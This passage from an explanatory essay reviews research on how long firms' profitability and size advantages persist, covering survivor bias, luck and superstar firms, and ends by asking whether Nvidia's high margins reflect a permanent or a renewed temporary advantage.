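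| 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | 73% above | 42% above |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | 95% above | 43% above |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | 106% above | 70% above |

Temporary gains faded faster after 1970, which Gschwandtner attributes to foreign competition. But the most profitable companies kept a larger permanent advantage. The samples contain only companies that survived the whole period, so they probably make success look more durable than it was.

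Over a longer period, even the seemingly permanent part may disappear. *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability* (Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković, 2020) followed 498 US companies that survived from 1980 to 2012. After about 25 years, it no longer found reliable differences between the companies' average returns, which clustered around 9.5% of assets a year. Gschwandtner's periods of about 20 years may have been too short to show this.

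Size lasts much longer than profitability. Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, studied US public companies from 1971 to 2022. Of those in the top fifth by profit rate, 33% were still there five years later, and 30% had left the stock market through mergers, failure or other causes. Of those in the top fifth by assets, 70% were still there five years later. Cisco and IBM fit this pattern, remaining very large long after their fastest growth ended.

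Researchers disagree about whether today's leaders are harder to displace. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) found that an industry's four largest companies have become less likely to lose that position since 2000. Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the change to spending on proprietary software, which supports the idea that CUDA protects Nvidia. Frank and Gao found no such change. The proportion of companies that stayed in the top fifth by profit was also 33% after 2000. These findings can both be right, because Bessen and colleagues rank companies by sales within an industry, and a company can keep its sales while its profit rate falls.

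Research on "superstar" companies is also divided. Ayyagari, Demirguc-Kunt and Maksimovic (2018) found that companies with exceptional returns still had higher growth and profits five years later. Their later paper, *The Rise of Star Firms* (2024), found that much of such companies' advantage disappears once the accounts include intangible assets such as research, and that these companies were as exposed to competitive shocks as others. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, studied 6,772 companies over 25 years and found that very few performed exceptionally well and that their exceptional performance rarely lasted.

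Luck alone can produce some long successes. Suppose there are 3,000 public companies, and each of the 600 in the top fifth by profit has a 33% chance of being there five years later, whatever its history. About seven of them would be in the top fifth at every five-year check for 20 years, and business writers would offer reasons for each one's success. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) tested this idea on US companies from 1965 to 2008 and found more lasting successes than chance would produce, but also enough lucky ones to mislead people who study only the winners. TSMC and ASML have clear technical reasons for their success, but someone who looked only at those two would still overestimate how often leads last.

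Nvidia's profits have already lasted longer than a typical temporary advantage. Its operating margin first passed 50% in the quarter to July 2023 and has stayed near or above that level since. With no permanent advantage and a persistence coefficient of 0.4, meaning that 40% of a lead in profitability carries over each year, only about 6% of the lead would remain after three years. Either Nvidia has a large permanent advantage, or growing demand has renewed a temporary one each year. These explanations are hard to tell apart while customers want more chips than the industry can make.
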